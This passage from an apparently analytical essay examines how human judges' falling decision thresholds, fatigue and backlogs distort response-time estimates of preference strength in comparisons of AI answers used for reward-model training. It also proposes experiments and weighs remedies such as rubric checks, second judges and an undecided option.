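A choice counts as +1 for the first answer and −1 for the second. The formula comes from rearranging the equation for the average length of a random walk to give the drift rate. If the bound falls during the decision, the bound height a is too large for slow comparisons, so the formula overstates weak preferences relative to strong ones.

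Suppose a judge's bound starts at 5 and drops by one after every five samples. In a clear comparison, where 90% of samples favour the better answer on average, the judge is almost always right and takes a mean of 5.7 samples. In a closer one, where 60% do, the judge is right 79% of the time and takes a mean of 10.6. The true drift rates are 0.8 and 0.2, so the first preference is four times as strong as the second. With a set to 5, the formula gives 0.87 and 0.28, a ratio of only about three. A reward model trained on such estimates would give too much weight to slight preferences.

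A change in the bound between comparisons would also distort the estimates. If a judge uses a fixed bound of 5 in the morning and, once tired, a fixed bound of 3 in the evening, the formula's estimate of the same preference will be 1.67 times as high in the evening.

Echenique and colleagues estimate the bound's height from the data, but they assume that it is constant and the same for everyone. They acknowledge that caution may vary between judges and over time. Their method recovered the average preferences of 98 people better than choices alone did. However, these people were choosing between amounts of money now and later, which involves far less reading than comparing two reports.

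Response times still carry some information when the bound falls. *Time will tell* (2018) proves that one can recover which option people prefer whether the bound is constant or collapsing, but a falling bound is a problem for estimating how strongly they prefer it. The method in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) also applies to extensions of the standard model, so researchers might be able to include a falling bound if they knew its shape.

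*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less. It uses only the order of response times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one judge or from one session. If the bound falls in the same way during every comparison, stronger preferences still tend to produce faster responses. If the judge also hurries towards the end of a session, the order becomes unreliable unless the method compares only judgments made at about the same time. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on simulated response times, but for language models they used agreement between judges instead, so it is unknown how well the method works with real response times to long answers.

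Long answers cause a further problem for all these methods because they take longer to read, however strong the judge's preference is. Sawarni and colleagues note that non-decision time may depend on the text. Non-decision time is also hard to separate from decision time, because the judge gathers evidence while reading.

### Tests a team could run

A team could plant the same factual error near the start of some answers and near the end of others, assign the versions to judges at random, and record how far each judge reads. If judges stop before reaching late errors even in close comparisons, where the earlier passages give little reason to prefer either answer, their bound may be falling. If they read to the end and late errors sway them more than early ones, early evidence is losing weight as they read. To distinguish a 70% detection rate from a 60% one with the usual 80% statistical power,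 the team would need about 350 comparisons in each group, which would take more than 700 hours if each took as long as in GDPval.

Another test is to ask judges for a provisional verdict and a confidence rating after each quarter of the reading. A judge who keeps reading at 70% confidence and later submits the same verdict at 65% has settled for less confidence than they earlier treated as insufficient, as Ackerman's diminishing criterion model predicts. That would not prove that their evidence bound had fallen, because a long delay can reduce confidence even when the evidence stays the same. Asking for provisional verdicts might also make judges commit to an early view, so a second group should judge the same answers without being asked for verdicts or ratings along the way.

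To test the effect of a backlog, the team could give judges batches of different sizes at random and show only some of them how many comparisons remain. All judges should get some of the same pairs, and their verdicts on these should be scored against expert-checked ones. As with fatigue, the team could compare the speed of verdicts, and the accuracy of quick and slow ones, to tell whether a backlog lowers the bound from the start, makes it fall faster or weakens the evidence. The team should log active reading time, because the delay between submission and verdict, which Yu and colleagues had to use, includes waiting time.

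Slow comparisons are also worth giving to fresh judges, mixed with quick ones and without labels showing which are which. Slow comparisons are usually harder, so a higher rate of overturned verdicts among them would not by itself show that the original judge had accepted weaker evidence. To account for difficulty, the team could take slow and quick pairs on which the fresh judges agree with each other equally often, and check whether the original judge's slow verdicts are still overturned more often.

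### Remedies and what they cost

A company can split the grading of an answer into separate checks, such as whether a figure is correct or a required section is present. Each check is a short decision, so the judge's decision criterion has little time to fall. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI on professional tasks, experts who made pass-or-fail judgments on objective criteria agreed 99.8% of the time. But agreement is so high partly because the questions are easy. Someone also still has to decide how much each check should count.

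The checks also take time. When Hwang and colleagues asked experts to assess relevance, coverage and citations before ranking three reports, the work took 90 minutes instead of 45 to 50. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), judges had to make 3,695 judgments about 12 reports, or about 308 per report. A judge with that many judgments to make on a single report may get careless about the later ones.

An "undecided" option would spare judges from guessing. If the judge in the example used it for all 300 slow comparisons, 88% of the remaining labels would be correct. The company would lose 92 wrong labels, but also 208 right ones, and it would have no labels for the closest comparisons. The option also gives judges an easy way to stop early. In Ackerman's word puzzles, people with a "don't know" button spent less time on each problem.

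Second judges could concentrate on the slow cases. Suppose a second judge repeats each of the 300 slow comparisons and a third settles any disagreement. If each judge is right 69% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the final verdict will be right 77% of the time. This requires about 430 extra judgments and corrects about 25 labels overall. At an hour per judgment, each corrected label takes about 17 hours. *ReportLogic* (2026), which had three people compare each pair of reports, paid about $28 per annotated instance.

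Giving the first judge more time may take fewer resources than adding a second, if the first stopped too soon and still has something to check. A second judge is more useful when the first has run out of ideas or keeps repeating the same ones. Neither helps much if all the judges tend to miss the same things.

Hiding the queue removes one reason to hurry and is easy to set up. But judges who cannot see the queue cannot prioritize urgent cases or plan their day. Hiding it would not reduce fatigue, and judges paid per comparison would still lose money by taking longer.

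Companies can also try to help judges get more evidence from each minute of reading. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against source documents. Those who saw relevant extracts were faster than those who searched the full document, with no significant difference in overall accuracy. Shorter deliberation is therefore not always worse. But 70% of the answers were correct, so overall accuracy depended mostly on recognizing correct answers. A company that adopts such a tool should separately measure how many wrong answers its judges catch.

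### When a judge should stop early

Some comparisons are not worth finishing, for example when two answers are equally good or when the choice between them depends on a fact the judge can't check.

In the example, continuing from a count of 2 to a count of 5 took about 15 samples and raised accuracy by 19 percentage points. If further evidence is no better than a coin flip in half of the slow comparisons, continuing to 5 takes about 18 samples and raises accuracy by only about 10 points. The judge might make better use of that time on a new comparison. If the answers are equally good, it also matters little which one the judge picks.

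This argument depends on the errors being random. Arbitrary picks between equally good answers will roughly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But if judges who give up tend to choose the longer answer or the one they read first, the reward model will learn that habit as if it were a real preference. A company can detect this by swapping the order of the answers and checking whether judges choose the longer answer or the first one more often in slow verdicts than in quick ones.

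A comparison may also be slow because one answer contains a serious mistake that is hard to find, which can feel the same to the judge as a tie. Guessing after ten minutes may be a good use of time if the answers differ only in style, but if one of them might contain a dangerous medical instruction, the judge should pass the case on with a note of what remains unchecked.
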